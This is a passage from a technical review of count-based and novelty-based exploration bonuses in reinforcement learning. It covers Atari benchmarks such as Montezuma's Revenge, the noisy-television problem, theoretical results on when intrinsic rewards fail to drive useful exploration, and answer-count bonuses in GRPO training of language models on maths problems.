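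Machado and colleagues use the *successor representation*, which lists, for each state, how often the agent expects to visit every state from then on, with later visits discounted. The agent starts with zeros and learns the list from experience, so the list's overall size can stand in for a visit count. The bonus is one divided by that size. If we measure size by the sum of the entries, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first visit to a state that leads to another new one gives a sum of 0.1 and a bonus of 10. As the agent finishes learning, the sum approaches 10 and the bonus approaches 0.1. The sum grows more slowly when a state leads to unfamiliar places, so it partly reflects what comes next, as Choshen and colleagues' E-values do.

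*Random network distillation* (RND), by Burda and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed, on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the squared prediction error, so RND doesn't calculate a count. The error shrinks as the agent sees a state, or others like it, more often.

### When are two states alike?

Each of these methods includes a rule, stated or not, for when two states are alike. If the rule treats every frame as different, every new frame has a count of zero, and if it treats all frames as the same, they share one count. The bonus is useless in both cases. Between these extremes, the choice of rule determines which states the agent seeks out. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this choice, although any density model implies some measure of distance between states.

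Sasikumar gives the example of Alice, who wants to try new restaurants and judges how new they are by their location. So she goes to a Chinese restaurant in a suburb she has never visited, although she has already eaten at many Chinese restaurants. If she had judged by cuisine instead, the restaurant would have seemed familiar.

Something similar may have happened in the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops across a pyramid of cubes. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, gave an agent a bonus based on prediction error instead of counts. Their method compresses each frame into a shorter code, predicts the next code from the current one and the agent's action, and rewards the agent when the prediction is wrong. After the first level, the colours change but the task stays the same. According to Stadie and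 colleagues, the predictor couldn't adapt quickly, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus. Two versions of their agent scored 3,291 and 3,263, while an ε-greedy agent scored 4,649.

The explanation is plausible, but Stadie and colleagues didn't test it, for example by keeping the colours fixed. Their Thompson sampling agent received no novelty bonus and did just as badly, scoring 3,251. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The bonus came from prediction error, so the case isn't direct evidence against visit counts. But pseudo-counts can have the same problem, because a density model that is sensitive to colour would also treat the second level as new.

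### Counting the features that predict value

Martin and colleagues propose measuring novelty with the same features the agent uses to predict value. Their agent estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of its features, and their density model uses those features too. They argue that the features must be relevant to the task, since otherwise the agent couldn't estimate values well with them. If Alice judges restaurants by cuisine and quality, she should also use cuisine and quality to decide which restaurants are new to her. The agent also doesn't have to learn a separate description of each state just for exploration.

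This argument has a gap, though. A set of features can be good enough for predicting value and still include many irrelevant ones, because the agent can give those a weight near zero. The density model doesn't use the weights, so an irrelevant feature can make a state look just as new as a relevant feature can.

This seems to happen in Freeway. Martin and colleagues set the bonus constant $\beta$ to 0.05 for all their games, and with that value their agent scored nothing in Freeway, while an ε-greedy agent with the same features scored 29.9. They report that an agent whose $\beta$ is too high stands still and collects bonuses for new arrangements of traffic. Many of the features that describe the traffic aren't needed to find the best policy. When they lowered $\beta$ to 0.035, their agent did better than the ε-greedy one.

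Making the density model more sensitive to features with large weights wouldn't solve the problem early in training, when the agent most needs guidance. The weights are least informative then, because the agent has no evidence about which features predict reward until it has found some.

Neural networks add another difficulty because they learn their features during training. A feature might respond to one thing at first and another later, so counts of it would mix the two. Martin and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to combine their method with such networks. Bellemare and colleagues noticed a related problem in their agent, whose density model learned much faster than its value network. The bonus for a state could therefore fade before the agent had learned the state's value.

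### Early results on Atari

Montezuma's Revenge became the best-known test for these methods because ordinary agents scored almost nothing in it. To leave the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Each level has 24 rooms, and rewards are rare.

Bellemare and colleagues trained a version of DQN on this game with and without their bonus. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it. Its average score was 2,461 then and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Both agents learned partly from the total reward that followed each action, in addition to DQN's usual step-by-step updates. Without this addition, the agent with the bonus still explored far more than the other agent, but its performance quickly got worse.

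The same kind of bonus helped much less with another learning algorithm, A3C. When training treated each lost life as the end of an episode, A3C scored 0.1 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames without the bonus and 142.5 with it. When training didn't do this, A3C with the bonus scored 1,127. Across 60 games, plain A3C had the best score in 26, A3C with the bonus in 24 and DQN in 8. But with the bonus, A3C failed to do at least 50% better than random play in only 10 games, down from 15.

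Martin and colleagues tested their feature-based bonus on five games they considered hard to explore. They compared it with ε-greedy exploration, using the same learning algorithm and features for both:

| Game | With feature-based bonus | With ε-greedy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,745.4 | 399.5 | 5 |
| Venture | 1,169.2 | 0.0 | 5 |
| Frostbite | 2,770.1 | 1,394.3 | 2 |
| Q\*bert | 4,111.8 | 3,895.3 | 2 |
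| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.9 | 2 |

The agents trained for 100 million frames, or 80 million on Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge, the ε-greedy agent rarely left the first room, while the agent with the bonus visited up to 14 rooms. These results are good evidence that the bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. The evidence from the other three games is weaker because they had only two runs each. On Q\*bert, the two agents nearly tied, and several algorithms without a count bonus scored over 10,000, although most of them trained for longer.

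The experiment doesn't test whether features that predict value are a better basis for counting than other features. Testing this would require giving the same learner a second bonus based on a different measure of novelty. The comparison with Bellemare and colleagues' agent doesn't answer the question either, because the two agents differ in both how they learn and how they count.

### Bonuses under one training set-up

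Such differences between agents made published scores hard to compare. For example, the pseudo-count agent had trained on 100 million frames and RND on 1.97 billion. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021, first presented at a conference in 2020), Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tested several bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames, with five runs per method. The agents with a bonus also used ε-greedy choice, so the comparison measures what the bonus adds to ε-greedy choice.

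On Montezuma's Revenge, the RND bonus and two kinds of pseudo-count bonus each reached an average score of about 5,000, far above ε-greedy. One kind of pseudo-count used Bellemare and colleagues' original density model, CTS, which predicts each pixel from its neighbours. The other used PixelCNN, a neural network that models images much better. Although newer, PixelCNN and RND did no better than CTS.

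On the other six games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible advantage for the bonuses. ε-greedy did best on Gravitar by a significant margin. These are some of their scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training:

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
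| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 2,790 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 954 | 991 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,426 | 1,435 | 1,220 |
| Freeway | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.7 |
| Q\*bert | 15,498 | 14,804 | 16,463 | 17,015 | 16,780 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,708 | 5,037 | 4,433 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 59 | 62 | 64 |

NoisyNets explores by adding random noise to the network's weights and uses no bonus. At this stage it was close to the count-based methods on Montezuma's Revenge, though those methods did better later. NoisyNets was the only method that improved noticeably on ε-greedy across all 60 games. The bonuses raised scores in a few games and lowered them by a similar amount in others, as CTS did in Seaquest and Robotank. On Q\*bert, two of the three bonuses did better than ε-greedy, so the poor result in Stadie and colleagues' experiment isn't typical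 of novelty bonuses.

Taïga and colleagues had chosen the size of each bonus to suit Montezuma's Revenge, which might have made it too large for easier games, so they tuned CTS and RND again on five other games. Scores rose on those five, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Even after a billion frames of training, only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge, and scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell.

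They suggest that Rainbow may already provide part of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and learns more often from the surprising parts, so it can learn a lot from a rare reward without reaching it repeatedly. Bellemare and colleagues also compiled their list of hard games when ε-greedy agents failed at them. With a stronger learner, some of these games may no longer require much directed exploration.

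The comparison could underestimate complete versions of the newer methods. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Taïga and colleagues note that they tested only RND's bonus, without other techniques that had been critical to its original results.

### Hard-exploration games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test new exploration methods on Montezuma's Revenge. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which includes such a test, describes bonuses based on state counts within a single episode as simple but computationally inefficient in complex environments with a lot of randomness.

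Other recent work adds bonuses to value estimates. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* compared its value bonus with bootstrapped DQN, which explores by acting on one of several value estimates. The value bonus did consistently better in all six Atari games where the two were compared. On Q\*bert, a rival method, ACB, settled on a suboptimal policy. But according to the paper, it is hard to tell exactly why an agent does well or badly in games this complex.

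The highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge come from methods that search for good routes instead of training an agent to maximise a novelty bonus. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It divides the game into *cells* and treats all states in a cell as the same place. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Go-Explore substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million points.

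Go-Explore needed cells based on knowledge of the game to do this. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses such cells from an earlier version of Go-Explore. Each cell combines the level, the room, the keys the player holds and a rough position. If cells left out the keys, a player at a locked door would be in the same cell with or without the key. Go-Explore without game knowledge scored only 43,791. The cells don't explain the whole gap, because the version with game knowledge also uses that knowledge to choose which cells to return to. In the settings that *TopoExplore* copies for this game, visit counts have no weight in that choice, which favours cells whose neighbours the search hasn't reached yet.

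GowU, the method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), does not use hand-designed cells. It runs many copies of the game at once, and each copy repeats a randomly chosen action for a few steps, with occasional random changes. If a copy loses a life, GowU resets it to the current state of the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favor of the largest RND error. A second phase then trains an agent to play well, starting near the end of the best routes and working backwards.

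| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GowU, after both phases | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |
| Go-Explore without game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,517 | about 16,211 | about 2,328 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |

The last three methods train an agent with a novelty bonus. GowU uses RND's measure of novelty, so its lead over them doesn't mean that their measures are worse. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error from the choice of winner on Montezuma's Revenge, the search failed, so the measure was essential to it. An agent trained with the RND error as a reward scored 8,152 points on that game, while the routes found by GowU's search led to a score of 196,312.

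The comparison is uneven, however, because GowU, unlike the three bonus methods, can reset the game to an earlier state. Resetting is easy in a simulator but often impractical for a physical robot. Mhammedi and Cohan also added a few rules for individual games, such as treating any loss of points in Pitfall as a death.

GowU gives novelty much less influence than a bonus does, because it compares scores first. A new state can never make up for a lower score, so the search won't give up points to explore a barren region. But the same rule would be a problem in the deep-sea example, where every step toward the chest carries a small penalty. GowU would pick its winner from the copies that had turned away from the chest, because they would have the highest scores.

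## Can an agent keep seeking novelty that teaches it nothing?

In Freeway, an agent with Martin and colleagues' count bonus could stand still and collect rewards for new arrangements of traffic. Those cars were still relevant to its task, because it eventually had to get past them. An agent can also come across something that keeps producing new sights but that it can learn nothing from, such as a screen of random static.

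### Ignorance and chance

An agent may fail to predict an outcome because it hasn't learned enough or because the outcome is random. Observation can remove only the first kind of uncertainty, called *reducible* or "epistemic" uncertainty. The randomness that remains is called "aleatoric" uncertainty. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* equates epistemic uncertainty with the information an agent expects to gain from its next observation.

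Suppose an agent scores heads as 1 and tails as 0. It knows that coin A is fair. It knows nothing about coin B, so it considers every probability of heads, $p$, equally likely. The variance of the next toss splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var(next toss)}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}_{\text{randomness}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}(p)}_{\text{reducible}}$$

| Coin | Randomness | Reducible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
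| A, known to be fair | 0.250 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, before any toss | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| B, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 0.248 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

The next toss is equally unpredictable in all three cases, so an agent that seeks unpredictable outcomes has no reason to prefer one over another. A visit count distinguishes the second case from the third. But it gives coin A the same bonus as the untossed coin B, even though the agent has nothing to learn from coin A.

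Whether data looks random also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the example of the digits of π. A short program can calculate all of them, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited run of previous digits can't predict the next one any better than by guessing.

### A television in the maze

Some exploration bonuses reward an agent for errors in its predictions. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of such errors. The agent may have seen few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may be too limited or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. The second leads to the *noisy-television problem*, in which an agent stays in front of a television showing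 static because it can never predict the next picture.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) turned this thought experiment into an actual experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They built a 3D maze of nine rooms in which an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from its starting point. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with a bonus for prediction error it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

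Burda and colleagues report that the television "drastically slows down learning", but in long enough runs the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. They had not noticed this problem in any of the games they tested, so they designed an environment to produce it.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes their agent as switching channels forever, which is stronger than what they found. But it also reports a similar distraction that nobody had designed. In a set of randomly generated mazes, an agent with a prediction-error bonus learned to fire its gun until it ran out of ammunition. The experimenters then removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered, using a score based on visited grid cells:

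| Bonus | With the firing action | Without the firing action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| Reachability | 475 | 492 |

The agent did worse with the prediction-error bonus than with no bonus. Taking away the gun hardly helped, and in videos the agent then seemed to get stuck near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view a lot. The reachability bonus rewards an observation only if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from places it remembers from the same episode. Firing a gun leaves the agent one step from where it was, so the shot earns no bonus.

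### When does a count lose interest?

Suppose a television has 30 channels, each with one fixed picture, and the agent gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ for seeing a picture for the $N$th time. After 3,000 random channel changes, it has seen each picture about 100 times, and the bonus is about 0.1 per change. After 300,000 changes, the bonus is about 0.01. The pictures are like 30 extra rooms with no reward in them, and the agent will leave once other places offer a larger bonus.

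Now suppose the television never repeats a picture. Every count is 1, so every change earns 1. Over 300,000 changes, the agent collects 300,000, compared with about 6,000 from the 30-channel television. No place the agent has already seen can match that, so an agent seeking only the bonus has no reason to leave. (A pseudo-count can avoid this if its density model treats one burst of static much like another.)

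*BeBold* (2020) proposes a count-based method and acknowledges that local randomness attracts agents that use counts. It suggests that this may explain the method's poor results on tasks involving chance, including one with moving obstacles.

Counts can also fail without any randomness if something else makes every observation new. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) tested NovelD, a method that counts visits within an episode, on a game whose observations included a clock. The clock made every observation unique, so every count was 1 and the method failed completely. The agent gets no guidance in this case, just as when every Atari frame is new, though it isn't stuck in one place. Counting only the text messages in the observations solved one task but failed on another.

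### The alarm environment

Noise can attract an agent even when there are far fewer things to count than the television's 30 channels. The agent compares bonuses, and a fading bonus for noise can still be larger than the bonus for a quiet display. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) construct an environment where this happens with only four possible observations.

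A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. It has one button for inspecting and two for playing, and the first press fixes its mode permanently. After that press, the agent alternately observes a display and the alarm. Each observation is one of four labels, numbered 0 to 3:

| Observation | If the agent inspects first | If the agent plays first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 or 1 if the alarm will never ring, 2 or 3 if it will | Any label, at random |
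| Display | Always 0 | 0 or 1 with one play button, 2 or 3 with the other |
| Alarm | 1 when it rings, otherwise 0 | 1 when it rings, otherwise 0 |

Where the table gives two labels, a fair coin flip determines which one applies. The agent knows all these rules from the start. It doesn't know whether or when the alarm will ring, and the active display gives no information about that.

The bonus comes from a simple version of Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count. A predictor starts with one imaginary sighting of each label. If the agent has seen label $o$ on $N(o)$ of $t$ observations, the predictor gives it a probability of $(N(o)+1)/(t+4)$. The pseudo-count formula then comes out at exactly $N(o)+1$, so the agent earns

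$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(o)+1}}$$

for seeing the label again, with $N(o)$ counted before the new sighting. A label seen $n$ times has therefore earned

$$S(n)=1+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

in total, which is slightly less than $2\sqrt n$. Because each further sighting of a label earns less, the agent earns more by spreading its observations over several labels than by seeing one label again and again.

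If the agent inspects, its display always reads 0 and so does the alarm, apart from the one time it may ring. At most two observations in the whole run can be anything else. Over $H$ steps, the agent's total bonus is therefore at most

$$2\sqrt H+2$$

If the agent instead always presses the second play button, about half its observations are 2s and 3s and most of the rest are 0s. Its total is at least

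$$2\sqrt{2H-4}-4$$

At $H=64$ these limits are 18 and 18.3, and the gap widens as $H$ grows. So for every $H \ge 64$, the best playing policy earns a larger total bonus than any inspecting policy. Even a small probability of inspecting would lower the expected total bonus, so every policy that maximises it skips inspection.

The actual difference is larger than the limits suggest. Viteri and colleagues give the alarm an even chance of never ringing and otherwise make each successive delay half as likely as the one before. On average, inspecting earns about 15.7 over 64 steps, while always pressing the second play button earns about 23.8. Over 10,000 steps, the figures are about 200 and 338. The proof uses a threshold of 64 only for convenience. The best playing policy already earns more over two steps, with 2 compared to 1.93 for inspecting.

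Without a time limit, the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer either choice, because under every policy the total bonus grows to infinity and the average bonus per step falls to zero.

Rewarding surprise instead of low counts doesn't help. If the agent earns $-\log_2 q$ for an observation to which it assigned probability $q$, the first press earns two bits on average in either mode, because all four labels are equally likely. The agent therefore earns no more for learning about the alarm than for seeing a random label. After that, it earns one bit each time from the active display's coin toss and nothing from the quiet display. With any discount factor below 1, the agent again skips inspection. Seeking surprise works better in a world without chance. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that surprise and information gain are the same in such a world, since an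 agent can only be surprised by something it didn't know.

### Can one record stand in for another?

Viteri and colleagues need a way to compare what two policies learn before they can call this a failure of exploration. They ask whether someone who has one policy's record could use it to forge the other's. The forger can use random numbers and as long a record as they like, but doesn't know how the alarm is set. In every possible world, the forged records must have nearly the same probabilities as the real ones.

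The forger can easily do this with an inspecting agent's record, by tossing coins to imitate the active display and copying the alarm observations. But a playing agent's record doesn't let the forger reproduce the answer that inspection would have given. Suppose the alarm has been silent for 1,000 alarm observations. It may never ring, or it may ring on the next one. The playing agent's record has the same probabilities in both cases, so the forger's answer must too, although the correct answers differ. The best the forger can do is guess, which gives an error of 1/2 in either case.

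If a policy inspects with probability $s$, the error is

$$\frac{1-s}{2}$$

however long the record is. A policy that always inspects has an error of zero and can also reproduce every other policy's record. It therefore explores strictly better than any policy that sometimes skips inspection.

The worst case overstates the usual loss. After observing ten silences, an agent with the prior above gives the alarm only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ringing later, and its average error soon becomes tiny. The worst-case error stays at 1/2 only because, however long the agent waits, some possible alarm would ring later.

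The result also assumes a policy that maximises the bonus exactly. A learning algorithm may never find such a policy, and it may try both modes and collect the answer while searching for one. The result also depends on counting labels, so a bonus that counted something else could favour a different choice.

The comparison is about information, not reward. If no later decision depends on the alarm, an agent loses no reward by skipping inspection. If the answer is useful, whether the agent inspects depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose the agent adds 0.05 times the bonus to its ordinary reward over 64 steps. Playing then earns at least 0.4 more in bonuses, so the agent skips inspection if the answer would bring it less than 0.4 in later reward. It could choose to inspect if the benefit were larger.

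### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, from 1990, sought prediction errors. In follow-up work in 1991, he instead rewarded agents for getting better at predicting. Such an agent soon earns no more reward in a dark room, where it can predict everything it sees, or from watching static, which it can never predict, because its predictions don't improve in either case.

For example, suppose an agent predicts random numbers with a variance of 1 by averaging the $n$ it has already seen. Its expected squared error is $1+1/n$, which soon levels off near 1. After 100 numbers, a bonus equal to the squared error still averages 1.01, while a bonus equal to the drop in expected error from seeing one more number is about 0.0001.

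An agent has to estimate its improvement from noisy results. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* does this with two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the predicted old error minus the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale.

In one test, an agent had to explore the positions and speeds of the car in MountainCar. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. These are average results from five runs of some of the methods, as a percentage of the possible combinations visited:

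| Basis of the bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from states seen in the same episode | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error on features linked to the agent's actions | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but several other methods covered more without noise. With noise, its lead over model disagreement was small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points for learning progress). In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, a distance-based method narrowly did best without noise. Learning progress did best both when one wall showed random pixels and when the agent saw random photographs whenever it stood idle.

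*Beyond Noisy-TVs* also shows that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the agent learns nothing, and is otherwise at least a constant times the information gained. This doesn't rule out a large bonus for little information, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will prefer the more informative of two actions.

Learning progress can be a poor guide when a pattern takes a long time to emerge. Schmidhuber's agent stops seeking data that its experience so far suggests it will never learn to predict. This keeps it from wasting time on static, but it could also make the agent abandon a pattern it would have learned to predict with more practice.

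Viteri and colleagues find another weakness in a form of learning progress that rewards *compression*, which means finding shorter descriptions of past observations. In their example, one of two buttons reveals an unknown bit (0 or 1) and the other shows the result of a coin toss. Every later observation repeats the first. Suppose the compressor has no information about which button is which. A record such as "1, 1, 1" is then equally likely from either button and has the same description whichever way the buttons are wired. Each policy therefore has the same expected reward under both wirings, so a policy that is optimal under one is also optimal under the other. Under one of the wirings, that policy presses the useless coin-toss button first.

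The proof shows only that at least one reward-maximising policy fails in this way. Giving the compressor information about how the buttons are wired could solve the problem.

### Rewarding information

An agent can also earn a reward directly for reducing its uncertainty about which world it is in. The reward is the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs, so watching a coin toss with known odds earns nothing. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau et al. design an ideal agent of this kind and show that it doesn't treat noise as information.

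In the alarm environment, an agent gains one bit of information immediately by inspecting and none by playing. The first alarm observation then adds an average of 0.5 bits if the agent inspected and 0.81 bits if it didn't, so the agent that inspected has still gained more in total (1.5 bits versus 0.81). An agent that maximises information gain inspects if it has a fixed time limit or discounts later gains.

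If the agent adds up its gains forever without discounting, it has no reason to inspect, because either choice eventually removes, on average, all two bits of its initial uncertainty. After ten alarm observations, the expected totals are already 1.999 bits with inspection and 1.993 without.

The way an agent measures a change in its beliefs can matter as well. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to learn four random bits. One action reveals all four at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. Suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities the agent gives to the 16 possible combinations:

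| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 4 | 3 |
| Total change in probabilities | 1.875 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the total change in its beliefs chooses the second action, which teaches it less, because that action changes its beliefs three times. It makes the same choice with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that maximises the total fall in entropy avoids this problem, because that total depends only on where its beliefs start and end.

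Information gain is also reliable when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them some chance. Viteri and colleagues prove that in this case, if one policy's record can stand in for another's but not the reverse, the first policy always gains more information in total, even without discounting. The tie in the alarm environment arises because there are infinitely many possible delays.

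For cases without such a guarantee, they build a score directly from the errors in reproducing other policies' records. For any set of possible worlds, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher score, but no general algorithm can calculate the score. They tested a simplified version on 22 small sets of worlds, planning three steps ahead and then measuring how well each policy's record could reproduce four-step records. The simplified version beat a reward for squared changes in belief in 18 cases, tied in two and lost in two. However, they designed the presentation and controls after inspecting these cases, and an earlier benchmark with criteria set in advance had produced no wins over the same reward.

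## Should language models be rewarded for rare answers?

When a language model works on a maths problem, each new state is the text so far plus the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) the model picks, and a checker always gives identical answers the same mark. The environment therefore has no source of randomness like the noisy television. Researchers have still added count bonuses when training these models, mainly because ordinary training makes their answers less varied.

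### Training on checkable answers

The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program marks each final answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average mark from the attempt's mark and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

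An approach that succeeds becomes more common in the next round, and the others become rarer. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model can end up putting much of its probability on single outputs. Researchers usually measure this narrowing with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and another always solves the first and never the second. The second model has a higher pass@1 (50% against 10%), but the first has a higher pass@32 (97% against 50%).

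During training, a model can become more accurate on a single attempt but less successful over many attempts. In *Count Counts*, a model's average accuracy on one attempt rose from 40.5% to 41.0% between steps 120 and 260 of GRPO training, while its success over many attempts fell from 65.8% to 61.6%.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that training also made the model try fewer different answers to problems it hadn't solved. Those problems produce no advantages, so if the model learned about each problem separately, its answers to them wouldn't change. Over a long run, the model in training solved fewer of its practice problems than the original model did with the same number of attempts.

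### What should be counted?

Counting exact states is useless for language models, as it was in Atari games. Two attempts rarely share the same text for long, so a designer has to decide which attempts count as alike.

Measuring the novelty of individual tokens takes the least computation, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise this score by writing incoherent text. Counting reasoning paths is closer to what researchers want, but harder. *BODHI* (2026) points out that two solutions may differ only in variable names or the order of terms in a sum, and that producing many such versions isn't meaningful exploration.

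Final answers are much easier to compare. Song and colleagues used a program that treats mathematically equivalent answers as the same, and found fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even with many attempts. But two different methods share a count if they reach the same answer.

A bonus for rare final answers can also persist after there is nothing left to learn about them. A problem might have 50 plausible answers, 49 of them wrong. The checker makes no random errors, so one try is enough to learn that an answer is wrong, yet a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ is still half its initial size on the fourth try. Once an attempt has succeeded, the trainer can rule out every other answer, including those the model has never given.

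The best argument for rewarding rare answers, even wrong ones, is that training changes the model's reasoning as well as its choice of answer. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer may contain a clever substitution that could help with another problem, followed by an arithmetic mistake. But a bonus for the answer reinforces all of that reasoning, including the mistake.

### Counting final answers

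Song and colleagues keep a count $N(x,a)$ of how often the model has given answer $a$ to problem $x$, and add to each attempt's advantage

$$c\,\min\left\{1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $c$ is 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the model. They call this UCB, after the bandit rule. The bonus changes only the reasoning and not the tokens of the final answer, so that the model can't earn it just by learning to write odd answers.

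With eight attempts, the bonus is too small to give a wrong answer a positive advantage if any attempt is right. When one attempt is right, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38, and a bonus of at most 0.2 leaves it negative. When all eight are wrong, they get the same mark, so only the bonus distinguishes them, and it favours the rarest answers.

UCB helped the models solve more practice problems, but it didn't consistently improve their scores on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that revisiting wrong answers harms what the model learns in general. They tried three changes:

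- **UCB-Mean** subtracts the average bonus of the other attempts in the group, so an answer gains if it is rarer than the rest.
- **UCB-Con** subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains on its first three appearances and loses after the fourth.
- **Batch** ignores history and penalises an attempt for each other attempt in the group that gives the same answer.

The first two rules treat familiar answers the same whether they are right or wrong, so they could penalise a model for solving a problem reliably. Song and colleagues prevent this by removing the bonus when every attempt in the group is right.

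On the easier of the two training sets, UCB-Con's constant is 1, so no answer can earn a positive bonus and the rule only penalises repetition. But subtracting a constant from every attempt's bonus doesn't change the average update. UCB-Con's advantage over UCB must therefore come from how training behaves with only a few attempts per problem, or from the exception for groups in which every attempt is correct, and it isn't evidence that UCB-Con is better at identifying which answers are worth trying.

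They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 7,500 easier or 3,840 harder problems, then tested them on four sets of competition maths problems. These are the scores at the end of training, averaged over three runs, with pass@1 first and pass@32 second:

| Method | Llama, easier | Llama, harder | Qwen, easier | Qwen, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
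| UCB | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| UCB-Mean | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 40.7 / 60.3 |
| UCB-Con | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

UCB-Con improved pass@1 in all four settings, but on Qwen with the easier problems its pass@32 was lower than with no bonus. Batch had the best pass@32 in three settings. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs. Some of the benefit comes from slowing a decline late in training. On Llama with the harder problems, plain GRPO's pass@32 peaked at 47.4, higher than UCB-Con's peak of 44.8, but then fell more than UCB-Con's did.

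These scores show whether the bonuses were useful, while Song and colleagues' counts of different answers show only how much the answers varied. In groups of eight attempts at unsolved problems, the Qwen model gave an average of 4.81 different answers with no bonus, 4.86 with UCB-Con and 5.39 with Batch. UCB-Con improved accuracy with hardly any change in variety within a group. In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained Llama on 996 problems that the original model had failed 512 times each. The bonuses led to more answers and more solved problems, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve results on the test problems with any method.

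Their theory also shows that counting answers relies on an assumption that what an agent learns from one reasoning path carries over to other paths with the same answer. Suppose there are $K$ reasoning paths but only $m$ final answers. If the right answer has only one path and each path must be learned separately, the agent may have to search on the order of $K$ paths. If seeing one path to an answer lets the agent recognise all the others, its regret depends on $m$ instead. Real models fall in between, since practising one solution makes some related solutions more likely.

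### Estimating counts along the reasoning

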